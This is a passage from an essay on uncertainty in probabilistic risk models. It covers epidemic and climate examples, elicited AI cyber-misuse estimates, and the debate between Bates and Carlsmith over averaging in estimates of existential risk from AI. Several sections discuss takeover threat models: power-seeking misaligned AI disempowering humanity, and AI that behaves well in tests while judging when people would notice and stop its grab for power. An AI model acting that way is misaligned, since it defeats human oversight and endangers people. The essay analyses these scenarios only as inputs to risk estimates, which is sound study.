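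*Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) quotes a later paper in which Annan and Julia Hargreaves used priors they considered reasonable and found an upper 95% limit for climate sensitivity close to 4°C. But an informed prior can lead an analysis to count the same evidence twice. In a study by Forest and colleagues, an expert prior narrowed the sensitivity range from 2.1–8.9°C to 1.9–4.7°C, but the IPCC cautions that such experts may already have taken the observed warming into account. The manager should therefore ask whether the epidemiologist who supplied a prior had already seen her city's case counts.

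### Dependence between inputs

The input condition can fail even if each input distribution, taken on its own, matches the reader's credences. Most simulations draw each parameter independently, which is appropriate only if learning the value of one wouldn't change the reader's credences about the others. For example, a more contagious strain might also be more likely to put the people it infects in hospital, in which case a high value for one parameter should make a high value for the other more likely.

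A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters that could be dependent, which is ten pairs for five parameters and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models are built on the assumption that parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified" because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A modeller can join separate distributions into one with a mathematical function called a *copula*, but somebody still has to decide how strong the dependence is. Jackson and colleagues warn that these estimates of dependence may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

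Observations can create dependence between inputs that had none. Suppose the manager doubts the figure of 100 cases on day 0. The modeller tries three starting numbers and three growth rates, all equally likely and independent. Each cell shows the number of cases on day 20 and then on day 50:

| Cases on day 0 | r = 0.06 | r = 0.095 | r = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 166, then 1,004 | 334, then 5,779 | **673, then 33,257** |
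| 100 | 332, then 2,009 | **669, then 11,558** | 1,346, then 66,514 |
| 200 | **664, then 4,017** | 1,337, then 23,117 | 2,693, then 133,028 |

Five of the nine combinations (56%) exceed 10,000 cases by day 50. Suppose the city counts about 670 cases on day 20, and the modeller discards every combination whose figure for that day is more than 10% off the count. Only the three in bold remain, and two of them (67%) exceed 10,000 cases by day 50. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood that is the same for every remaining combination and zero for the rest.

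Among the remaining combinations, a higher starting number always goes with slower growth. But each starting number and each growth rate still appears once, so a report that listed the parameters separately would show no change. Anyone who drew independently from those lists would get 56% again, and two thirds of the draws would contradict the day-20 count.

In climate models, the plausible values of one input can depend on another. Aerosols, fine particles mostly from burning fuel, cool the planet by an uncertain amount. The IPCC explains that high climate sensitivity is hard to rule out because strong aerosol cooling could have nearly cancelled the effect of greenhouse gases during the twentieth century. High sensitivity is therefore consistent with the observed warming mainly if aerosol cooling was also strong. A modeller who takes the ranges for sensitivity and aerosol cooling from a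 study based on the temperature record, then samples them independently, will produce many simulations that don't match the observed warming.

### Elicited inputs in models of cyber misuse

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used structured elicitation to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyber attacks. They modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

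The researchers used historical data to set the values for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, and an expert reviewed each model. The data are incomplete because victims often don't disclose attacks. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked what value each factor would have if attackers had a system that could solve cybersecurity test problems up to a given difficulty. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert, made in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

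In the ransomware scenario, where both humans and the language model gave estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. In the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from the language model, so someone who adopts those results is deferring to it rather than to credences that a person reported. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

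To combine the estimates, they fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers. For quantities they used the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit a, a peak at m, an upper limit b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. For each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws all the factors from that expert's curves. This preserves some dependence between factors, because an expert who is pessimistic about one may be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers to make 10 attempts each, and another expects 100 attackers to make 100 each. Drawing both factors from the same expert gives 100 or 10,000 attempts, with an average of 5,050. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, half the draws would give 1,000 attempts, which neither expert expects, and the average would be 3,025.

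The width of an interval can matter as much as the best guess. In seven scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss, but in two they reduced it. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of its intervals. The historical estimates often had a long upper tail, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric intervals, which lowers the expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. For example, a PERT distribution with its peak at 1 has a mean of 2.3 if its limits are 0 and 10, but a mean of 1 if they are 0.5 and 1.5.

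The output is a distribution over the *mean* annual loss, which is easy to misread as a forecast of next year's loss. If an attack happens about once in ten years and costs $10 billion, the mean is $1 billion a year. Experts might agree on that mean almost exactly, yet most years would bring no loss and a few would bring $10 billion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* raises the possibility of statements such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages. To make such a statement about a particular year, the modeller would also have to describe how losses vary from year to year. Otherwise the event condition fails, because the modeller is counting runs in which the mean exceeds $Y, while the reader is asking about the actual loss.

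Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, using an index called Borgonovo's delta. The index compares the distribution of total loss across all draws with the distribution that would remain if one factor were known. The further apart the two distributions are, the more that factor contributes. All four factors contributed similar amounts, so a study that settled only one of them would leave much of the uncertainty.

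However, the index doesn't correct for overconfidence in the experts' intervals. If an expert is too sure about the damage per attack, damage will look like a minor source of uncertainty. Some experts may have been too sure, because those whose best guesses are far from the group's average should give wider intervals, and not all of them did. The correlation between distance from the average and interval width ranged from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another.

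## Averaging when each run yields a probability

When infections happen at random, each run of the outbreak model can yield a probability of a surge instead of a yes or no. Suppose half the draws are slow growth rates, which give a 5% chance of a surge, and half are fast ones, which give 75%. The manager needs a single probability to compare with 50%, the threshold at which opening the overflow ward becomes worthwhile.

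If she accepts the model and its inputs, that number is the arithmetic mean, 40%. This follows from the law of total probability. If 1,000 cities each had a growth rate drawn this way, about 500 would have slow growth, and 25 of those would have a surge. Of the 500 with fast growth, 375 would have one. That makes 400 surges in 1,000 cities, so 40 cents is the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if there is a surge.

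Other ways of averaging give different prices. Forecasters sometimes take the *geometric mean* of the odds, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here the odds are about 0.053 and 3, so their geometric mean is about 0.40, or a probability of 28%. If the manager sold tickets at 28 cents, she would expect to pay out 40 cents on each.

### What the spread is for

The mean does not show how much the probability varies from run to run, and therefore how far the manager's credence could move if she learned the growth rate. Here it could fall to 5% or rise to 75%. If every run had given 40%, learning the growth rate would not have changed her credence.

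The difference affects how much a study of growth would be worth to her. The ward costs $1 million and saves $2 million in a surge, so with a 40% chance of a surge, opening it would lose $200,000 on average, and she keeps it closed. Suppose a study could show whether growth is slow or fast before she decides. If it found fast growth, which has a 50% chance, she would open the ward and gain $500,000 on average (75% of $2 million, minus the $1 million cost). The study is worth up to $250,000 to her. If every run gave 40%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because she would keep the ward closed whatever it found.

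### Carlsmith's six steps

In a dispute about the risk of catastrophe from AI, the choice of average changed the estimate by a factor of six. The dispute concerns a calculation in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which divides one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. For each step, Carlsmith estimated the probability that it happens, given that all the previous ones have. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability that all six happen.

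The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the same steps. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. In the table, an AI system is *aligned* if it doesn't seek power in ways its designers never intended.

| Step, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
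|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
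| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to about 10%, apparently without publishing new numbers for the steps.

### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates objected that such calculations treat six very uncertain numbers as exact. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization that wanted to test its own views on AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented, and said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would change its plans considerably.

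Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step because the fund assumed in its question that AGI is invented. Bates replaced it with the condition that nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task, since the fund was asking about AI that had escaped control. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers.

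The geometric mean of the 5,000 products was 1.6%. About 51% of the products were below 3%, and Bates concluded from this that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. About 5% of the products were 50% or higher.

Many of the products are small because a high probability for one step cannot offset a low probability for another. In Bates's illustration, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a product of about 1%. Even if the sixth step is certain, the product stays at about 1%.

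Bates took the method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that we see no sign of other intelligent life, even though the universe seems to have so many places for it that we should expect it to exist. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, each with a single assumed value. The paper replaced these values with realistic distributions and found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

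The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### The coin objection

One reader replied with a thought experiment. You flip a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Before you flip anything, your credence that the chosen coin will land heads should be 50%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and, by symmetry, 9.9% for tails. These add up to only about 20%, although the coin is certain to land heads or tails.

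Bates answered that the 1.6% was a geometric mean of *odds*, converted back to a probability. For the two coins, this method gives the correct 50%, but only because their odds, 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, cancel. Suppose the first coin instead lands heads 49% of the time. In 1,000 repetitions you would get about 245 heads from it and 5 from the other, so your credence in heads should be 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone who relied on it would refuse a bet that wins $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails, although the bet gains $5 on average.

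The geometric mean also depends on how one describes the same situation. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball, and you draw it in two stages, choosing an urn and then a ball. The urns could be set up in any of these ways:

| Urns | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a 9.9% urn, 50% of a 10.1% urn | 10% | 10% |
| 50% chance of a 1% urn, 50% of a 19% urn | 10% | 4.6% |
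| 90% chance of a 0.1% urn, 10% of a 99.1% urn | 10% | 0.3% |

You are equally likely to draw a dangerous ball in all three cases, so a method that gives three different answers cannot measure your credence. In the extreme case, each urn contains only safe balls or only dangerous ones. The basic outbreak model is like this because each run yields either 0 or 1. The arithmetic mean is still 58%, but the geometric mean of the odds is undefined. Bates had a similar problem with respondents who answered 0% or 100%, and changed their answers to 1% and 99%. As a result, the calculation treated someone who wrote 99.9% as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

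The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%. A reader could have seen that 1.6% was too low to be a credence even without that figure, because if 5% of the runs have a risk of at least 50%, those runs alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

When a reader asked for the calculation, Bates multiplied the six arithmetic averages of the survey answers and got 9.74%. The small difference from 9.65% probably comes from missing answers. The simulation was unnecessary for the credence because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, however widely the quantities vary.

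Bates's essay contrasts the 1.6% with 18.7%, described as an estimate without uncertainty. The 18.7% comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds at each step and multiplying the six results, whereas the 1.6% comes from multiplying first and then averaging. The comparison makes uncertainty seem to reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten, but with arithmetic means throughout, uncertainty makes almost no difference.

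### Bates's replies

Bates thought the choice of average mattered much less than the shape of the distribution, and did not insist on the geometric mean. The essay compares anyone who relies on an average to a shopkeeper who learns that people have 1.97 legs on average and orders trousers to fit. An average risk of 10% may be just as unrepresentative if the actual risk is either 1% or 50%.

A bettor needs a price that is fair given all the worlds she might be in. That price is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities in those worlds, so a mean of 10% is fair even if the risk isn't 10% in any of them. The arithmetic mean is also the best forecast under the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from 0 or 1. Bates suggested that a scoring rule might favour the geometric mean, but withdrew the remark when a reader questioned it.

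People thinking about the Fermi paradox can also make the mistake of averaging the number of civilisations when the question is whether there are any besides ours. Bates quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average is five billion, but the probability that we are alone is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 0% in one case and 100% in the other. Applied to Bates's survey, the same rule gives a credence of about 10%.

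Bates gave a better example, about a house. An estate agent tells you that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. Then a builder tells you that an electrician called Smith wired some of them, and that those have a 50% chance, while the rest have a 1% chance. It is now worth finding out who wired your house. If it was Smith, you can sell it or replace the wiring, and if not, you can save money on insurance. This is another example of the value of information, which you could not have seen from the 10% figure alone.

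The distribution also matters because a fire can happen in more than one year. An overall risk of 10% means about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. If every house had a 10% risk each year, the chance of at least one fire in five years would be 41%. With the builder's two kinds of house it is 22%, because the fires are concentrated in Smith's houses. Until you learn more, though, the fair premium for any single year is still based on 10%.

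Bates drew a similar lesson for AI, arguing that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, especially whether people could contain an AI that tried to take power. If the risk turned out to be low, the world could avoid building defences worth trillions of dollars. This would be a good use of the spread if the spread represented different states of the world that researchers could tell apart.

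### Disagreement and uncertainty

The spread in Bates's results comes from differences between respondents and may be quite unlike any one respondent's uncertainty. Two people might both put the risk at 50% for different reasons. One thinks that an event as random as a coin flip will decide the matter in 2040. The other thinks that aligning AI is either easy, with a 1% risk, or extremely hard, with a 99% risk, and has no idea which. Research on alignment could greatly change the second person's estimate but wouldn't affect the first person's. If every respondent answered 50%, Bates's method would show no spread, whichever of these views they held.

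If a quarter of a survey's respondents say a step is almost impossible and three quarters say it is almost certain, they may disagree about the difficulty of a technical problem, which nobody can change, or about who will build advanced AI, which governments might influence. A reader who made this point concluded that the survey could not show whether efforts to reduce the risk are worthwhile.

Combining different people's opinions is a separate problem, and the case for using the geometric mean of odds is stronger there. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a group of sceptics gave 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

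The arithmetic mean barely changes if the sceptics' estimate is 0.0012% rather than 0.12%, although the lower figure expresses a hundred times more confidence. The geometric mean reflects this difference. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if both groups learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean even here. In one of its examples, one expert gives something a 10% probability, another gives it 1%, and you know nothing about the subject or which expert to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If you think one expert has the right model and the other's opinion adds nothing, you are like someone who doesn't know which coin she is holding, and the law of total probability gives 5.5%. If you think each expert knows something the other doesn't,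 the law doesn't determine how to combine their probabilities, and the geometric mean is a reasonable choice.

Each of the 5,000 products mixes answers from up to six people, so nobody held most of them as opinions. This counts against defending Bates's use of the geometric mean on the grounds that the products are opinions to be combined. One reader sensibly proposed first combining the experts' estimates of each parameter, possibly with a geometric mean, and deciding how uncertain to be about it. The next steps are to run the model and take the arithmetic mean of the results.

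### The Analytica model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project rebuilt Carlsmith's calculation in Analytica, a program that shows models as diagrams of linked variables. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six steps or select those of experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The model can also replace each probability with a distribution whose width matches the disagreement between reviewers. Its builders call this *meta-uncertainty*.

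With Carlsmith's numbers as the starting point, widening the distributions lowers the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The mean falls slightly because the program holds each step's median constant instead of its mean. The builders conclude that more uncertainty only appears to make the world safer. They recommend using the distribution's mean for decisions, and they treat its width as a sign of how much new information would change one's beliefs.

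The median is a poor guide to the overall risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of 50%, so the risk is 25%. Now suppose each step's probability is either 10% or 90%, equally likely and independent of the other. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is only 9%, but their mean is still 25%.

Suppose instead that a catastrophe happens *unless* two safeguards both work, with the same probabilities. The risk is 75% if each safeguard has a 50% chance of working. If each chance is either 10% or 90%, the median risk rises to 91% and the mean stays at 75%. Someone using the median would therefore conclude that uncertainty about the safeguards lowers the risk in the first case and raises it in the second.

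### Steps that move together

The mean of a product does change if its factors depend on one another:

E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the mean, and the covariance, cov, is positive if high values of x tend to go with high values of y. In the example with two steps, suppose it is equally likely that both probabilities are 10% or that both are 90%. The product is then 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41% instead of 25%.

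Carlsmith's report gives reasons to expect something like this with AI. More capable systems could be better at behaving well in tests, so that people deploy them, and better at judging when people would notice and stop an attempt to gain power. If AI turns out to be very capable, people are more likely both to deploy it and to fail to contain it.

A person who answers carefully can allow for this without calculating a covariance. In the example, her credence in the first step is 50%. If that step happens, she should be 90% confident that both probabilities are 90% rather than 10%. Her credence in the second step, given the first, is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and her credence in both steps is 50% of 82%, or 41%. If she doesn't update on the first step and answers 50% again, she gets 25%.

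Mixing people's answers destroys this dependence even if everyone has answered carefully. In an example another reader put to Bates, Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the average is 47%. If the computer instead picks each step's probability from Aida or Bjorn at random, the mean product is 2.6%. Murray and colleagues avoided this problem in their cyber models by drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert.

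Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but found few strong correlations between the survey answers and thought independence a reasonable assumption. At a reader's suggestion, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the products, which gave about 17%, compared with 9.65% when answers from different respondents were mixed. Some of the gap may come from missing answers, but the respondents' beliefs about different steps evidently tended to be positively correlated. Bates accepted that the method might have cut the result by about half and considered this tolerable when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten, but an error of that size matters more to someone who wants to know whether the survey supports the fund's 15%.

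### Why long chains give low answers

Several readers complained that the step-by-step format favours low answers. People who are unsure often say 50%, because anything else feels overconfident, and six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, the same as Bates's headline figure. Six answers of 80% give 26%, and six of 95% give 74%, so small differences in how boldly people answer change the result greatly. Respondents who don't take the earlier steps as given will also usually answer too low.

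Some evidence supports the complaint. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their answers for the separate steps. In Bates's survey, the average direct estimate was 23%, compared with 19% for the product. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. These gaps are only suggestive, because the average or median of many people's products can differ from the product of their averages or medians even if each person is consistent.

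A chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step. Carlsmith's fourth step requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, but an AI might gain power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without doing that damage first. Nate Soares, who reviewed the report and put the risk above 77%, argued that the chain should instead list the many things that must go right for humanity to survive. That chain can overstate the risk, because it can leave out ways for people to survive when some of those things go wrong.

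Bates replied that a model should multiply or add probabilities according to how the world works, and that critics who prefer another structure should publish one with numbers. That is a fair challenge, but Carlsmith's structure could still be wrong even if no critic met it. Bates also tested a shorter, four-step version, which produced fewer extremely low results but hardly changed the geometric mean. This test merged steps without adding any new route to catastrophe, so it does not address the complaint about missing routes.

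### A race against alignment

Carlsmith's chain doesn't include dates, so it cannot represent people solving the alignment problem before a catastrophe happens. In a second essay, Bates replaced it with a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a nuclear war. Bates kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages but drew the dates for each run from the survey answers. The outcome that came first was the result of that run.

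Including the race between a solution to alignment and a catastrophe lowered the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was to be one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. If every run used these median dates, the solution would always come a few years too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and when the runs draw from all the dates, it sometimes comes in time. In the same model, moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk.

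This fall has a different cause from the drop to 1.6%. Each run ends with a winner, and the 6.7% is an ordinary share of runs, so the choice of average does not affect it. The risk fell because the new model includes a way to avert the catastrophe, much as the hospital manager's credence fell when she allowed for restrictions. Some of the fall came from runs in which other disasters happened first. Bates also assumed that a solution to alignment would arrive all at once and reduce the risk from out-of-control AI to zero. If it came in stages or protected only the developers who adopted it, the same dates would give a risk closer to 9.8%.

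## What varying the parameters cannot reveal

When Bates replaced Carlsmith's chain of steps with a race against alignment, the estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Sampling more answers for the original steps could not have produced that change, because every run left out the race. *Structural error* is the difference that remains between a model and the world even with the best parameter values. All of a model's runs share this error, so their spread does not show how large it is.

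In the earlier example, the epidemic's growth rate falls steadily, and cases rise from about 870 on day 20 to 9,000 on day 50, which the hospitals can just handle. A constant growth rate of 0.108 matches the count on day 20 but predicts about 22,000 cases on day 50. The constant rate that gives 9,000 cases on day 50 is too low earlier on, giving only about 600 on day 20.

Fitting the model to data can make the problem worse. If the modeller keeps only the rates that match a precise count on day 20, the remaining rates are all close to 0.108, and nearly every run predicts a surge that doesn't happen. The runs agree because the data have narrowed r to a small range, but a reader could easily take their agreement as a sign that the forecast is reliable.

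### One climate model in 414 versions

Climate scientists use *perturbed-parameter ensembles*, which are sets of runs of a single model with different parameter values. Stainforth, Aina and colleagues reported on a very large one, run on volunteers' home computers, in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels* (2005). They used a version of the UK Met Office's climate model and varied six parameters that control clouds and rain, such as how fast ice falls and how quickly rising air mixes with its surroundings (the entrainment coefficient). Each parameter took two or three values that experts considered plausible.

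Each simulation covered 45 years: 15 to calibrate the flow of heat in the ocean, 15 with unchanged carbon dioxide for comparison, and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide. The researchers extrapolated the climate sensitivity from the warming in the last phase. They analysed 2,578 simulations, many of which differed only in their starting conditions. After discarding unstable runs and averaging those with the same parameters, they had 414 versions of the model. The simplified ocean caused six of these to cool when carbon dioxide doubled, so the researchers left them out too.

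Sensitivity in the other versions ranged from 1.9 to 11.5°C, more than twice the range among the separately built models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Most versions had sensitivities near 3.4°C, the unperturbed model's value, and 4.2% had sensitivities above 8°C.

That 4.2% depends on which values the researchers chose to try, although it looks like a probability of extreme warming. Leaving out all versions with an altered cloud-to-rain threshold raises the share above 8°C to 4.9%, while leaving out those with an altered entrainment coefficient lowers it to zero. Because every version above 8°C has an altered entrainment coefficient, giving those values half the weight they had in the design would reduce the share to 2.1%. Stainforth and colleagues call the chosen values "relatively arbitrary". They add that experts tend to underestimate uncertainty, and that the physical meaning of many of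 these parameters is ambiguous, which makes it hard to say what a credence about them would be.

Observations did not narrow the range. The researchers compared each version's simulation of the present climate with measurements of temperature, pressure, rainfall and the exchange of heat between sea and air, and every version did at least as well as other leading models. The researchers concluded that they could not give an objective probability distribution for climate sensitivity. They had shown, for the first time in a model of this kind, that a model can have a very high sensitivity and still simulate today's climate about as well as other models.

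The 414 versions also shared the rest of the model. They all divided the atmosphere into the same 19 layers and treated the ocean as a single layer whose currents moved the same amount of heat every year. Processes that take centuries, such as changes in the deep ocean and the ice sheets, were missing from every run, so varying the six cloud and rain parameters could not show how much those processes matter.

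### Models built by different groups

A *multi-model ensemble* collects models from different research groups, whose equations differ. When the models disagree, at least one must be wrong. *Laplace's Demon and Climate Change* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2013) cites the IPCC's projections of rainfall for the end of this century. For Spain, the southern United States and large parts of Latin America and Africa, fewer than two thirds of the models agree even on whether rainfall will increase or decrease.

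Models that agree may still all be wrong. Dethier explains in *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts* that nobody designed these ensembles to cover the full range of possibilities. Each group tries to build the most accurate model it can, so it follows methods that have worked for others, tunes the model to observations and rejects assumptions that lead to odd results. The models therefore cluster, and the ensemble contains fewer extremes than a random sample would. The models also share the limits of today's computers. Frigg and colleagues note that a model with grid cells more than 100 km wide cannot represent the Andes realistically and leaves out the southern half of Florida.

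Suppose 20 models each estimate climate sensitivity with two errors, one shared by all the models and one independent for each model, both with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Averaging the 20 estimates reduces the independent part of the error to 0.11°C but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the average has a typical error of 0.51°C. Someone who saw only the spread of the estimates and assumed all the errors were independent would calculate a typical error of 0.11°C.

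Frigg and colleagues argue that we cannot sample from all possible model structures as we do from all plausible parameter values, because nobody can define the class of all possible climate models. Even if somebody could, there would be no obvious way to spread probability over it. Even a flat range for a single growth rate raises this second problem, which is far worse for a set of equations.

### A slightly wrong model of a fish pond

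Perhaps a small structural error does little harm. To find out, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, invented a fish pond, so that they could compare a forecaster's model with the truth. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster believes that the population changes from week to week by a rule known as the logistic map:

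xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

A small population grows quickly under this rule, and a crowded one collapses. The true rule is

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε) · 4xₜ(1 − xₜ) + ε · (16/5) · (xₜ − 2xₜ³ + xₜ⁴), with ε = 0.1

The two rules look quite different but give almost the same results. If the forecaster's rule gives y for next week, the true rule gives y − 0.02y(1 − y). The difference is largest when y is 0.5, where it is 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity.

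But the logistic map is chaotic, which means that nearby populations move apart quickly. The gap between them doubles each week on average, so an error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.64 by the eighth. Here both rules start from a population of exactly 0.3:

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

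A forecaster who doubted the coefficient 4 could draw it from a range, but that would not recover the true rule, because each run of the model would still keep the coefficient fixed. The true rule behaves like a logistic map whose coefficient, 3.92 + 0.08y, changes from week to week between 3.92 and 4.

Forecasters usually cope with chaos by running the model from many starting points. In the experiment, the forecaster does not know the exact population but has an ideal probability distribution for it, given what anyone could observe. Frigg and colleagues represented this distribution by 1,024 starting points, moved them all forward under both rules, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but were almost completely separate after eight. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg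 and colleagues explain that the forecaster is then almost sure that the population will be below half the pond's capacity, while under the true rule it will almost certainly be above half.

The researchers repeated the calculation for 2,048 starting distributions. They measured the difference between the forecaster's distribution p_F and the true one p_T by the *relative entropy*:

S = ∫ p_F ln(p_F / p_T) dx

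This score is zero if the distributions are identical and could reach about 10.4 in the experiment. The pair described above scored 8.2. After eight weeks, almost half of the pairs scored 7 or more, and the forecaster's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

To see what such errors cost, Frigg and colleagues imagined the forecaster running a casino. Bettors choose a bin and win if the population is in it four weeks later, a period over which the two distributions still look alike. A winning bet returns the stake divided by the forecaster's probability for that bin, so £1 on a bin with a probability of 1/8 returns £8. Nine bettors start with £1,000 each and stake 10% of their wealth in every round. The first bets on bins to which the forecaster gives a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to the ninth, who bets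 on those below 1/256.

After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine bettors had at least ten times the money they started with, and the other two were broke. The researchers then gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game with the 2,048 starting distributions. Most casinos went bust within a few rounds, and none lasted longer than 40. The bettors knew no more than the casino did. Bradley and colleagues report that such bettors made no consistently large gains against a casino that used the true rule.

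Much of the damage seems to come from outcomes with tiny forecast probabilities. When comparing distributions, the researchers assigned a probability of 1 in 32,768 to any bin that no run had reached. If the casino used the same figure, one winning bet of £100 on such a bin would pay almost £3.3 million. In the 2013 version of the experiment, the casino could also set its odds as if no outcome had a probability below a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 5%, only two bettors made money, and with 20% the casino stayed in business. The experiment therefore gives stronger reason not to treat an event as nearly impossible because no run produced it than not to rely on a model's larger probabilities.

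### The hawkmoth effect

Sensitivity to starting conditions is popularly known as the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues call the damage from small structural errors the *hawkmoth effect*, and argue that it threatens far more than fish ponds. Their argument depends on the idea of *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its trajectories only a little. In outline, they argue that:

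1. Models of complicated nonlinear systems always have some structural error.
2. If the system is not structurally stable, even a small error can eventually produce very different trajectories, and so very different probabilities.
3. There is no general reason to think that nonlinear systems are structurally stable, and some mathematical results suggest that they typically are not.
4. Outside a thought experiment, modellers cannot compare their probabilities with the true ones, so they cannot tell when the two have come apart.

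They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction first has to argue that it is structurally stable.

They support the third premise with several decades of mathematics. Structural stability is typical of systems that change continuously on a two-dimensional surface, but those systems cannot be chaotic. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems in higher dimensions have no structurally stable system close to them. A later theorem by Judd and Smith implies that if a chaotic model has structural error, none of its trajectories stays consistent with observations of the real system forever.

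In 2013, Frigg and colleagues presented this theorem as a general argument that the problem in the pond example occurs in all structurally imperfect nonlinear models. In the version published in 2014, they more cautiously call the growing gap between the two probability distributions a plausible assumption and say they know of no rigorous proof of it. This caution was sensible, because a model trajectory can become distinguishable from the observations and still remain close to them.

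The philosopher Eric Winsberg and several co-authors have disputed the argument. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat it as an argument by analogy, which is weaker wherever climate models differ from the pond in relevant ways. One possible difference is what people want to predict. In the pond, the forecaster's distribution and the true one look alike again after 16 and 32 weeks, because both have settled into a similar long-run pattern, and climate scientists are often interested in long-run patterns. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns. They also argue, in the 2013 version, that a climate with rising carbon dioxide has no fixed pattern to settle into.

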